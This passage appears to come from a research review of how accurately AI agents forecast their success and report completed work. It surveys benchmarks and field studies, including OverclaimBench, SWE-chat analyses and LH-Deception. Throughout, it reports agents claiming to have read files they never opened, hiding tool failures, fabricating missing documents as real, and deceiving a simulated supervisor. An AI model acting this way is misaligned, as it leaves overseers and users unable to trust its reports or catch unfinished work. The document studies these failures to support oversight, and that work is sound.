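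Adversarial review raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task and lowered the expected calibration error for all three models. But an instruction to find fault could reduce this error just by lowering every forecast, because forecasts that are far too high become more accurate when they fall. To test whether the reviewers had learned anything about the patches, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the forecasts fell on good and bad ones.

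| | Fall on patches that passed | Fall on patches that failed | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

Adversarial review only lowered GPT's forecasts across the board. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated forecasts into observed success rates, corrected them much better. It cut the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for adversarial review. The recalibrated forecasts were probably all fairly close to 35%, because the originals barely separated good patches from bad ones, so they would be little help in choosing which patches to check. Unlike adversarial review, Platt scaling also needs a record of past outcomes, which a new overseer won't have.

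For Gemini and Claude, the forecasts fell further on the bad patches, which suggests that the reviewers found real faults. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so the result is promising but needs a larger test.

Agreement between overconfident models was very weak evidence that their forecasts were right. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work about whether the attempt would succeed, counting any forecast above 50% as a "yes". Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so nearly all of these shared predictions must have been of success. In the adversarial reviews, the models agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. The two conditions differ in timing as well as instruction, because the adversarial reviewers had a finished patch to read. Overconfident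 models can agree and be wrong for much the same reason that two searches by similar agents can overlap heavily and miss the same papers.

### How much is done and how it will end

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model controlled a simulated body through 100 household chores, such as washing its face and then eating some bread. Each chore is a list of conditions, and the simulator records which of them hold, so researchers can measure how much of the chore is complete at any moment. In about half of the runs, something went wrong without an error message, such as the agent dropping the mop. At every step, the model reported which conditions it had met and whether its last action had helped, and predicted which conditions it would have met by the end.

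Forecasts of the final result started near complete success and fell towards the truth as the run went on, though most were still too high at the end. Reports of what the agent had already done became less accurate, and by the later stages the models were overstating their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can usually report correctly at the start, when it has done nothing, but later has to check which actions worked and whether earlier results still hold.

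Much of the overstatement came from counting activity as progress. One model picked up an eggplant, ate it, and reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress on eating the bread. Others counted opening a cupboard to look for something, or took credit again for a condition they had already met. When a model falsely reported progress and also revised its forecast, its estimate of how much it would eventually complete rose by 30.6 points on average, while the accuracy of the forecast fell by 27.3 points.

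The models' confidence separated correct predictions from incorrect ones better than it did in the coding experiments. Before starting, the models nearly always predicted that they would meet every condition, and their confidence in that prediction had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87. One reason may be that the chores range from waving a hand to long sequences of actions, which makes the hard ones easier to identify.

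Recalibration reduced the calibration error for every model and every type of report. For Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgments of whether its last action had helped, the error fell from 20.4% to 0.03% because recalibration put all the confidence scores into a single bin. The original scores had an AUROC of 0.53, so they barely distinguished actions that helped from actions that didn't. The recalibrated scores are a real example of the flat column in the table of invented forecasts.

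Coding agents are also bad at predicting how much time they will use. In a 2026 experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rebuilt programs from their compiled versions and documentation. GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes on average and took 17.5. Opus 4.8 predicted 99 and took 85, but it came this close mostly because its usual guess of about an hour and a half matched its longer runs. On its short runs, it overestimated about as badly as GPT-5.5 did. On a wider set of tasks, the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated the length of their successful runs by factors of 3.1 and 9.9.

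After finishing, agents with access to a clock almost always reported the elapsed time correctly. Removing all timestamps from their transcripts roughly doubled their errors. Transcript length alone had a correlation of 0.91 with the true time.

In the same experiment, agents scored their finished programs out of 100. The true score was the percentage of hidden tests passed. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for some programs that scored below 50. But Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10 points. For example, it gave itself 86 for programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

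This exception to the general pattern is weak, because Opus 5 scored about 97 on average, which left it almost no room to overrate itself. Both Opus 5 and Sol did badly at rebuilding the programming language PHP, scoring 7 and 14.5, but each guessed about 70. The older models had to estimate their scores as part of the original task, whereas the newer ones answered a separate question afterwards, which might have led them to give more modest estimates. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because Sol answered the same separate question and still overrated itself.

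### Confidence on hard web searches

BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. Answering them is similar to searching for a paper that settles a question, except that every BrowseComp question is known to have an answer. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) had two models search for the answers and give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 100. The better model was right only 53% of the time when it stated a confidence of 90 to 94. Both models were almost never right when they stated a confidence below 70.

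The instructions help explain the low scores. They told the agents to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one, so an agent that had found nothing had to guess and could show its doubt only in the score. An overseer who took a confidence of 60 at face value would expect the answer to be right more often than not, but in practice a 60 meant something close to "not found".

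Badly calibrated scores can still be useful for deciding when to try again. Ou and colleagues had the agent start over whenever its confidence fell below a threshold set using other questions. With gpt-oss-120b, this raised accuracy from 33.8% to 52.1%, with an average of 3.8 attempts per question. A majority vote among ten attempts reached only 47.5%. Yet the agent found the right answer in at least one of ten attempts on 70.3% of the questions, so on many questions it could find the answer but neither method could identify it.

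More recent models show the same overconfidence on similar questions. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) has 300 questions that require searching Korean websites and allows ten searches for each.

| | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7% | 37.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 17.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 11.3% | 56.6% |

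The three models in the middle were about equally accurate, but GPT-5.4-mini's calibration error was twice DeepSeek's. An overseer therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy alone how far to trust its confidence. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), an earlier test in Chinese, found a wider spread in calibration error, from 9% for OpenAI's DeepResearch to 73% for GPT-4o, which had no access to the web.

Searching may make agents overconfident. *Look It Up* (2025) compared models with and without web search on the same questions and found that search made their answers more accurate overall but their confidence less reliable. For GPT-5-mini, both the calibration error and the Brier score nearly tripled. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) attributes the overconfidence to the feedback agents get from search. A faulty program often crashes, but a search engine nearly always returns something, whether or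 not it answers the question. The agent then treats having searched as a reason to believe its answer. If that is right, the problem should be worst when the correct answer is "no such paper exists", because the search will still return papers that look relevant.

The way a search ended was sometimes a better guide to whether the answer was right than the agent's stated confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents, with the evidence for each answer buried among many irrelevant files. Sánchez reports that confidence was the same for right and wrong answers. But GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 88% of the questions where it stopped searching on its own, and on only 44% of those where it used up its search budget and had to answer anyway. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 87% and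 72%. The questions that used up the budget were presumably harder, which an overseer would want to know. The study has a single author, who works at a company and whose own audit found that several of the conclusions depended on how the grading program matched answers.

### Forecasts during a proof search

The most informative forecasts in this group came from proof searches in Lean. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gave a model five attempts at each of 244 competition problems. If all five failed, the same model read the attempts and Lean's error messages and estimated the chance that a longer search would succeed. The table shows how many theorems the longer search then proved, excluding those the system could finish by automatically repairing a failed attempt.

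| Forecast | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 2 of 23 | 1 of 29 |
| 10% to 30% | 5 of 11 | 7 of 14 |
| 30% to 60% | 9 of 11 | 14 of 17 |
| 60% or more | 11 of 13 | 14 of 18 |

If forecasts in the same row are counted as ties, the AUROC is about 0.86 for each model, far higher than any AUROC in the coding experiments. The forecasts in the middle rows were too low. Across both models, the search proved 48% of the theorems given a 10% to 30% chance and 82% of those given a 30% to 60% chance.

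The forecasts partly caused these results, because theorems rated below 10% got two rounds of search instead of ten. Acharya and colleagues checked this against three other methods that spent their full budget on the low-rated theorems, and those methods proved at most two of them. They also gave every theorem the full budget, and the search proved one more theorem with Haiku and five more with Luna. Even if all five of those extra theorems had been rated below 10%, Luna's AUROC would have been about 0.78.

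These forecasters had an advantage over someone reviewing a patch, because they had seen five attempts fail and Lean had identified the step where each one went wrong. They could also recognise some theorems as unprovable because the formal statement was false. The models marked 21 theorems as false, and the search proved only one of them. This fits the idea that agents judge themselves better when their tools report errors. They may not judge open conjectures equally well, since a good student competitor could prove any of these theorems that was stated correctly.

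An overseer can also forecast success from the failed attempts without asking the agent. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, trained a simple statistical model to predict whether the next attempt at a lemma or theorem would succeed. The model used the number of attempts so far, how similar the proofs were, and how varied Lean's error messages were. Stopping when the forecast was too low to justify the cost saved 28.2% of the computing cost on average, compared with always allowing a fixed number of attempts. Using only the number of failures saved 13.4%.

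A forecaster that knew the true chance of success for each lemma would have saved 71.9%. But when Rögnvaldsson and colleagues added random errors of about three percentage points to those true chances, the saving fell to 27.7%. Forecasts have to be very accurate to be useful here, probably because many lemmas have a small chance of being proved in any one attempt. An agent that forecasts 5% when the truth is 1% is off by only four points, but it will lead the overseer to expect a proof after 20 attempts instead of 100.

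### Luck, feasibility and sample size

An agent can know its abilities well and still get a low AUROC, because the result of a single attempt is partly luck. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and a 20% chance of solving each of another 50. It will solve about 35 of them, like GPT-5.2 Codex. A forecaster that knew all these chances would have an expected AUROC of only about 0.66, because the agent would solve about 10 of the harder tasks and fail about 25 of the easier ones. If every task had the same 35% chance, perfect knowledge of the chances would give an AUROC of 0.50. Researchers could distinguish bad luck from poor self-knowledge by running each task many times and comparing the forecast with the share of runs that succeed.

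Luck averages out over 100 tasks, so it can't explain the overconfidence. The average is also much easier to predict than the result of one attempt. Anyone with a log of past results could have predicted that GPT-5.2 Codex would solve about a third of similar tasks.

These experiments also mostly don't test whether agents can judge if success is possible at all, which is the hardest part of forecasting an open-ended search. The coding tasks came from real changes to software, the web questions had known answers, and another prover had already solved the 85 problems from which Rögnvaldsson and colleagues took their lemmas. An agent could be perfectly calibrated on feasible problems and still badly overconfident on open ones. For example, if it forecast 60% for every conjecture and proved 60% of those within reach, but only 40% were within reach, it would prove 24% overall. The attempts were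 also short. Kaddour and colleagues recorded runs of up to about 15 minutes, and the longer proof searches took three to five minutes per theorem.

Developers have since replaced the models in the earlier experiments, so the exact gaps are out of date. The newer models in *EmbodiedMonitor* were still overconfident, while the theorem forecasts from models of the same generation were often too low, so an overseer can't apply a standard discount to every agent. The safest approach is to collect forecasts from the same agent on the kind of task it will do, but that takes a lot of data. With 100 tasks, the confidence interval for an AUROC was about 0.25 wide, and halving that width would take about 400 tasks. An overseer can collect 400 results from quarter-hour coding tasks in a few days, but not from proof searches that each last a month.

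## Experiments that compare reports with records of the work

An overseer can check an agent's account of finished work against the transcript as soon as the account arrives, but can't check a forecast until the search ends. In several recent experiments, researchers compared accounts with records for hundreds or thousands of runs. Their results depend heavily on what they used as the record and on who decided what each report meant.

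### Claims to have read every file

In OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues released in September 2026, an agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief. The five tasks are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), the vetting of 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off, and reviews of a cloud infrastructure configuration (100 files), a payments service release (221 files) and a software team's backlog (519 documents). Each set fit in the working memory of all eight proprietary models, so they didn't need to skip files to save space. The instructions did not pressure the agent to look thorough, and they asked it to explain how it had scoped its review.

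To measure reading, the researchers first listed the lines in each file that appear in no other file. They counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the result of a tool call. Listing a file's name or compiling its code didn't count, but a single line found by a keyword search did. They also counted files read by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts.

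Twelve models finished 1,140 runs and left at least one file untouched in 774 of them (67.9%). For each of these 774 runs, an AI judge compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and chose one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Share of incomplete runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaim | 52.8% | Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and wrote that it had read them all in full |
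| Omission | 27.5% | GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but never mentioned the 85 it hadn't opened |
| Admission | 19.6% | Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and that the unread ones were the main gap in its review |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The models differed in how often their runs were misleading and in what way.

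| | Runs with untouched files | Overclaim | Omission | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

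The last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete runs. Gemini refused the three code reviews, so its figures come from only 40 runs. The four open-weight models gave misleading reports in 65% to 85% of their incomplete runs.

Grok-4.6 ranks as the most honest model in the table if only false statements count, but Claude Opus 5 ranks first if omissions count too, even though it overclaimed six times as often as Grok. Which of the two is safer to work with depends on whether an overseer would notice that a report never mentions how many files the agent read.

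Agents missed more of the planted defects when their reviews were incomplete. Those that touched every file missed 32.4%, while those that overclaimed missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times as many. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete. The false claims probably didn't cause the misses, since agents reported 83% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and only 2% when they hadn't. The figures also pool tasks of different difficulty, and the proof review had the hardest defects and a high share of admissions.

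A complete record of what a model read does not prove that the model checked it. In a separate test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model only a file containing a faulty proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change, and then approved the proof. It also wrote that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one in the file with no justification. The transcript of such a run would still show that the model had opened the right file and read every line.

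### Delegation and the AI judge

Sharing the work among subagents should make it easier to read everything. To test this, Smyth and colleagues had six models do the same reviews 600 times without subagents and 600 times with them.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with untouched files | 342 | 195 |
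| Misleading reports among those runs | 276 | 183 |
| Admissions among those runs | 66 | 12 |

With delegation, misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to 31%, so the overseer was better off. But reports on the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading 94% of the time, up from 81%. The main agent may not know what its subagents skipped. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The remaining gaps may also have been smaller and easier to overlook.

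The tool calls show which files an agent touched, but the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, decides what the agent's report claims. Smyth and colleagues had it judge all 774 incomplete runs eight more times. Its verdict was the same every time for 91% of them, and most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an omission. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could be consistently wrong or lenient towards other Claude models. To find out, people would have to classify a sample of the reports themselves.

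A file counts as touched if the agent saw any part of it, so this measure also misses some false claims. In the proof review, GPT-5.6 Sol saw only 57% of the lines but wrote that it had read all 240 files. The run still counts as complete because it saw part of every file. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

These rates probably don't apply to easier work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a much stricter standard and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

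### Reporting the current stage

A reviewing agent in OverclaimBench reports once, at the end. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested whether agents can report progress throughout a task. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer with a problem such as a slow mobile connection. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, meaning that it was gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had finished.

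A program found the true stage by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated phone system and reading the resulting state. It did this before anyone looked at the agent's tag. In one task, the connection had to reach 200 megabits per second but measured 27.5, so the task was unfinished even though the agent had declared it done. The system's state is the same whether the agent is gathering information or ready to act, so the program accepted either tag before the first change.

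Eleven models did the full set of telecom tasks, and four of them left out the tag at least 90% of the time. The table shows how often the other seven gave the right tag. It also includes Claude Opus 5, which did most of the tasks.

| | Midway through the task | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 68% |
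| Grok-4.6 | 54% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48% |

The first five models were least accurate midway through the task. Between 82% and 90% of their wrong tags at that point understated their progress by naming a stage before the first change, and the rest claimed that the task was finished. Understating progress is the opposite of what the agents did in OverclaimBench, but it can still mislead. An overseer who reads "ready to act" might think there is still time to intervene when the agent has already changed the customer's settings.

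The last three models were accurate midway but slow to report completion, and all their wrong tags after completion named an earlier stage. They may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved. The benchmark counts most tasks as complete once the settings are right. Before any such confirmation, GPT-6 Astra reported completion at none of 42 checkpoints and Gemini at none of 19. GPT-6 Astra also never reported completion after transferring a customer to a human, which completes some tasks under the benchmark's rules but doesn't solve the customer's problem. Wang and colleagues detected confirmations by searching for keywords, so they don't claim to have shown that caution caused the late reports. If it did, the models were using a different definition of "finished" from the benchmark's, and an overseer could avoid the problem by defining the word in the instructions.

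### Wrong reports and missing ones

A report can also be counted as missing because of its formatting. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, so the original scoring program found no valid tags and gave the model 0% at every stage. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the table uses a second scoring with the wrapper removed.

Wang and colleagues built a test bed called StageIF to separate wrong reports from missing ones. It has 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. In each, the model sees a fixed conversation history and produces only the next turn, and the correct tag is set in advance. For example, if the history shows that the agent has moved a meeting but hasn't yet notified the participants, the model should write a message with the tag for unfinished work. It could instead choose the wrong tag, garble the tag, leave it out, or send the notifications without writing a message.

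Six of the seven models in the main comparison did significantly worse before the task was finished than afterwards. The gap was largest for Qwen3.5-35B, which was right 98% of the time at the end but at most 22% of the time at earlier checkpoints. In most of these failures, the model left out the tag or made a tool call instead of writing a message. The tag was wrong in 14% of responses just after the first step and in less than 2% elsewhere. But in τ²-bench, nearly all the mid-task errors of the three weakest models were wrong tags, so an agent that names the wrong stage in one setting may leave out the report in another.

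Wang and colleagues tried several changes to the instructions, and none generally closed the gap. Telling the model the true stage closed at most about a sixth of it, which suggests that working out the stage wasn't the main difficulty. Replacing the four tags with a single constant tag didn't generally help either. Adding a reminder at the end of the conversation raised accuracy by at most 9 percentage points, compared with gaps of 29 to 89 points. With the reminder, models left out the tag less often but still called tools when they should have reported. Turning on extended reasoning replaced some kinds of failure with others. The models had little trouble with the format itself, since they followed an instruction to tag only their final message 99% of the time.

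Requiring reports may also reduce how many tasks agents complete. In another test, agents whose runs depended on stage tags completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks than agents that ran until they stopped calling tools. Of the runs with tags, 23% ended because the agent left one out, and only 2% because it claimed completion too early. The two groups had different instructions and different stopping rules, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of reporting. But a system that stops whenever a report is missing will abandon some searches for no good reason.

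When Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6% to 64%, even though the task was just as unfinished as before.

### When success is impossible

Other researchers have studied this situation more directly by giving agents tasks they can't complete, where an honest agent should admit failure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models with five kinds of obstacle. Developers have since replaced all 11 models. The table shows how often the models hid the obstacle from the user.

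| Obstacle | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files is broken | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is next to it | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72.0% | 30% to 97.5% |
| The requested file doesn't exist | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

In the third row, the models answered from the other file without mentioning the switch. The tasks in the last row are the closest to a search for a paper that doesn't exist. In 45% of them, the agent wrote the missing document itself, saved it under the requested name and presented it as real. Guo and colleagues didn't count a file as fabricated if the agent gave any hint that it was synthetic.

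GPT-5 was the exception, disclosing the problem in every task with a nonexistent file. But it hid the failure in 72.5% of the tasks where it had no download tool, so an agent that admits one kind of failure may still hide another.

The required answer format strongly affected how often agents hid failures. Many tasks told the agent to pick one of several options or reply only in a fixed format, which left no obvious place to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the rates of hidden failure on the first two kinds of task fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. An explicit instruction to report problems and not to guess also helped, but these models still hid 25–50% of failures.

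In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 requests, each with a record of a tool call that had already failed, and had people read the 3,600 replies. With ordinary instructions, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of replies. The rate fell to 9.3% when the instructions banned unsupported claims, and to 0.8% when they required separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action.

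The 22.8% rate depends heavily on the mix of requests. Among the first three models tested, the rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice between options and close to zero when the user simply made the request. The user demanded a choice in a fifth of the requests, and those requests produced about 60% of these models' false claims. Nearly all the other false claims came from requests urging the agent to conceal the failure. The web-search agents in the previous section were under similar pressure, because they were instructed never to reply that they couldn't find an answer.

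Zhu and colleagues included no requests where the tool had worked, so the 0.8% doesn't show whether the separate fields would make agents deny real successes. They also didn't report having a second person check the labels.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra were tested in both this study and OverclaimBench. Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success in 34% of replies after a visible tool failure, and falsely claimed a complete review in 64% of runs where it had left files unread. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 25% and 34%. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but an unread file may be easier to ignore because it produces no error message.

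A small test by one person supports this explanation. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what ...* describes 160 runs in which two models attempted simple tasks in a web browser. A program then compared each claim of success with the state of the page. The agents falsely reported success 91 times and never admitted failure. But when the author cut off the session midway, so that the login page reappeared, one model reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. An agent that overlooks a bug or a relevant paper gets no such sign that something went wrong.

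An agent should also recognise an impossible task early. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed tools that agents needed and measured whether the agents stopped. Even the best model wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, often using two to five times as many tokens (units of text) as stopping early would have used. Models also completed hundreds of the supposedly impossible tasks, and GPT-5.5 alone completed 223. So researchers can be wrong even about tasks they designed to be impossible, and someone overseeing a search for a proof knows much less about whether the task can be done.

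### Long projects with a supervisor

Most of these tests last a few minutes and end in a single report. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a longer relationship between two models. One works through 14 linked consulting tasks for a startup, and the other supervises it, giving feedback after each attempt and keeping a running score of how much it trusts the worker. Unexpected events add pressure. For example, the worker may learn that part of a survey is missing or that investors will withdraw unless they get a report within two weeks. Afterward, a third model reads the whole history and marks each step where the worker was deceptive.

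Across 11 models, this auditor marked between 21% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 79% (DeepSeek V3) of steps as deceptive, most often for making things up. In a separate comparison of two models, deception became more common as pressure rose from low to high. At the highest level, however, GPT-4o became more honest and often responded to the event by saying something about being reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly ignored an instruction about how to cite documents, then claimed to have "internalized" it while still citing them incorrectly.

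The auditor found 7.1% more deceptive steps when it could read the whole history than when it saw only the step right after each event. Some of the extra cases were omissions or false statements that came several turns after the event. An overseer who reads only the latest progress report would miss these, although the auditor found most of the deceptive steps without the whole history.

Xu and colleagues also had people check some of the auditor's judgments, but these judgments are still weaker evidence than a log of tool calls. If the worker gives a market size that appears in none of the documents, the auditor has to decide whether it is an estimate, a mistake or a fabrication. The supervisors lost the most trust in the models that the auditor marked as deceptive most often, but the supervisors and the auditor were all language models reading the same text, so their agreement doesn't confirm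 that the auditor was right.

### What a record can settle

The designs trade certainty against the range of reports they can test.

| | Source of the truth | What someone must still judge | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Text in the results of tool calls | What the report claims | Careless reading of files the agent opened |
| Wang and colleagues | State of a simulated system, or a script | Almost nothing, since a program reads the tags | Any claim that doesn't fit one of four tags |
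| Guo and colleagues | An obstacle that the researchers created | Whether the reply discloses it | Unfinished work on tasks that can be done |
| Xu and colleagues | Another model's reading of the project | Whether a statement is deceptive | A fabrication that fits the rest of the history |

Records can't settle every claim about an agent's actions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected in real coding sessions, and couldn't classify 56 of them because the records didn't show the state of the work at the time. An overseer can reduce this problem by logging more, such as a copy of the files after every step.

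A record of the work can be used to check what an agent says it has done, but no record, however detailed, can establish how close the agent is to a solution. The transcript may show that an agent tried only four approaches when it reported six, and Lean may reject the proof of a lemma that the agent said it had proved. But even if every such claim is confirmed, the last unproved lemma could still be easy, hard or false. The researchers in these experiments avoided this problem because they had either defined what counted as finished or created the obstacle themselves.

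A record can still undermine the agent's reasons for thinking it is close to success. If the agent says it is optimistic because it tested the last lemma on every number up to a million, but its log shows that the test stopped at ten thousand, the overseer has reason to trust the forecast less. So an overseer should ask for those reasons along with any claim to be close.

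## Overstated progress in everyday use and its likely causes

The experiments so far used tasks that researchers had designed, often to be difficult or impossible. *SWE-chat*, by contrast, is a public dataset of about 6,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work and chose to share the logs. Four research teams have used it to study how agents report on that work. Their estimates of how often agents misreport range from about 2% to 37%, largely because the teams counted different things.

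### Sessions, reports and complaints

The 2% figure comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which the research group Transluce released in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the agent had oversold its work in each of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. Overselling meant that a user who read only the agent's messages would think the work was more complete or better tested than the transcript showed. Claude found overselling in 34.7% of the sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

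Overselling counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent used a broken tool to ask the user sixteen questions about a planned feature and got only empty answers. It made up the user's choices and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow. In a milder case, an agent listed a new sidebar link under "Verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page. It had some reason to think the link was there, because it had written the link itself and the new version was live. An overseer deciding how often to check reports needs the 34.7% figure, because the 1.8% figure covers only severe cases and leaves out ones like the sidebar link.

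Yang and colleagues, who also classified the claims that agents had withdrawn, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of a separate random sample of 435 work reports. This is close to Transluce's figure, but it is a share of single reports rather than whole sessions, and it includes wrong explanations of technical problems. The results of a later test on 2,356 individual claims from these reports imply that about a fifth were false or unsupported.

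In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined SWE-chat with a second collection to get 20,574 sessions. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, or about 3,640, the agent had misreported its own work. At most 18% of the sessions therefore contain such a misreport, and the share is lower if some sessions contain several. The count excludes false reports that the developer didn't notice or corrected without comment.

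*Failure as a Process* (2026) looked only at failed runs and found that command-line agents claimed success with fake evidence in 26% of them. At that rate, an agent that failed 30% of its tasks would do this in about 8% of all runs. But most searches on open conjectures fail, so someone overseeing them would see a rate much closer to 26%.

| | What the rate is a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | SWE-chat sessions, any overselling | 34.7% |
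| | SWE-chat sessions, severe overselling | 1.8% |
| | Transluce's own sessions, any overselling | 5.7% |
| | Transluce's own sessions, severe overselling | 0.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports with a false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes in which a developer objected | 22.6% |
| *Failure as a Process* | Failed runs | 26% |

The same judge applied the same rules to both sets of sessions, so different definitions can't explain the gap between 34.7% and 5.7%. The people and tasks were different, and the models may have been too. Within SWE-chat, the rate ranged from 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (37 sessions) to 17% for Claude Opus 4.7 (46 sessions), but these are small samples, and developers may give different models different work.

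The studies that use SWE-chat share its biases. Claude models wrote about 95% of the agent responses that Tang and colleagues labelled in it, and the sessions date from January to April 2026. The similar figures from Transluce and from Yang and colleagues come from this same dataset, so they support each other less than figures from two separate samples would. They also mostly describe models that Anthropic has since replaced.

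Tang and colleagues found that between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message, but misreporting made up a growing share of their objections. This doesn't show that false reports became more common, because objections overall became rarer. The growth was also not statistically significant when the researchers looked separately at agents built into code editors and agents run from a command line. Misreporting was a larger share of objections in command-line sessions (27%, against 20% in code editors), and these sessions were concentrated in the later months.

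### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much agents leave out of their final reports. Of the 5,851 sessions in their copy of SWE-chat, 5,115 had both a final report and a usable log. On average, the report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so most of the omission is ordinary summarising. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code.

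A short report is therefore not a sign that something went wrong, but it gives an overseer very little to check. "I searched the literature and found nothing" could describe five searches or fifty. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the final reports and asked it to list the kinds of actions the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. The model recovered about a fifth of the log.

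They also tried to measure how many claims were false, but decided they couldn't trust the result. The language model that compared claims with logs accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. One claim the person rejected was "All tests pass", in a session where the agent had searched through the test files but never run them. Transluce also used a language model as judge, with a second model to argue against every severe verdict. This helps remove false alarms but doesn't help find cases the judge missed.

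Reports that admit a problem seem to be much more reliable than reports of success, though the sample is small. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, and compares their final reports with the records. Nine reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed completion, but none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure did so.

### Real work, wrong conclusion

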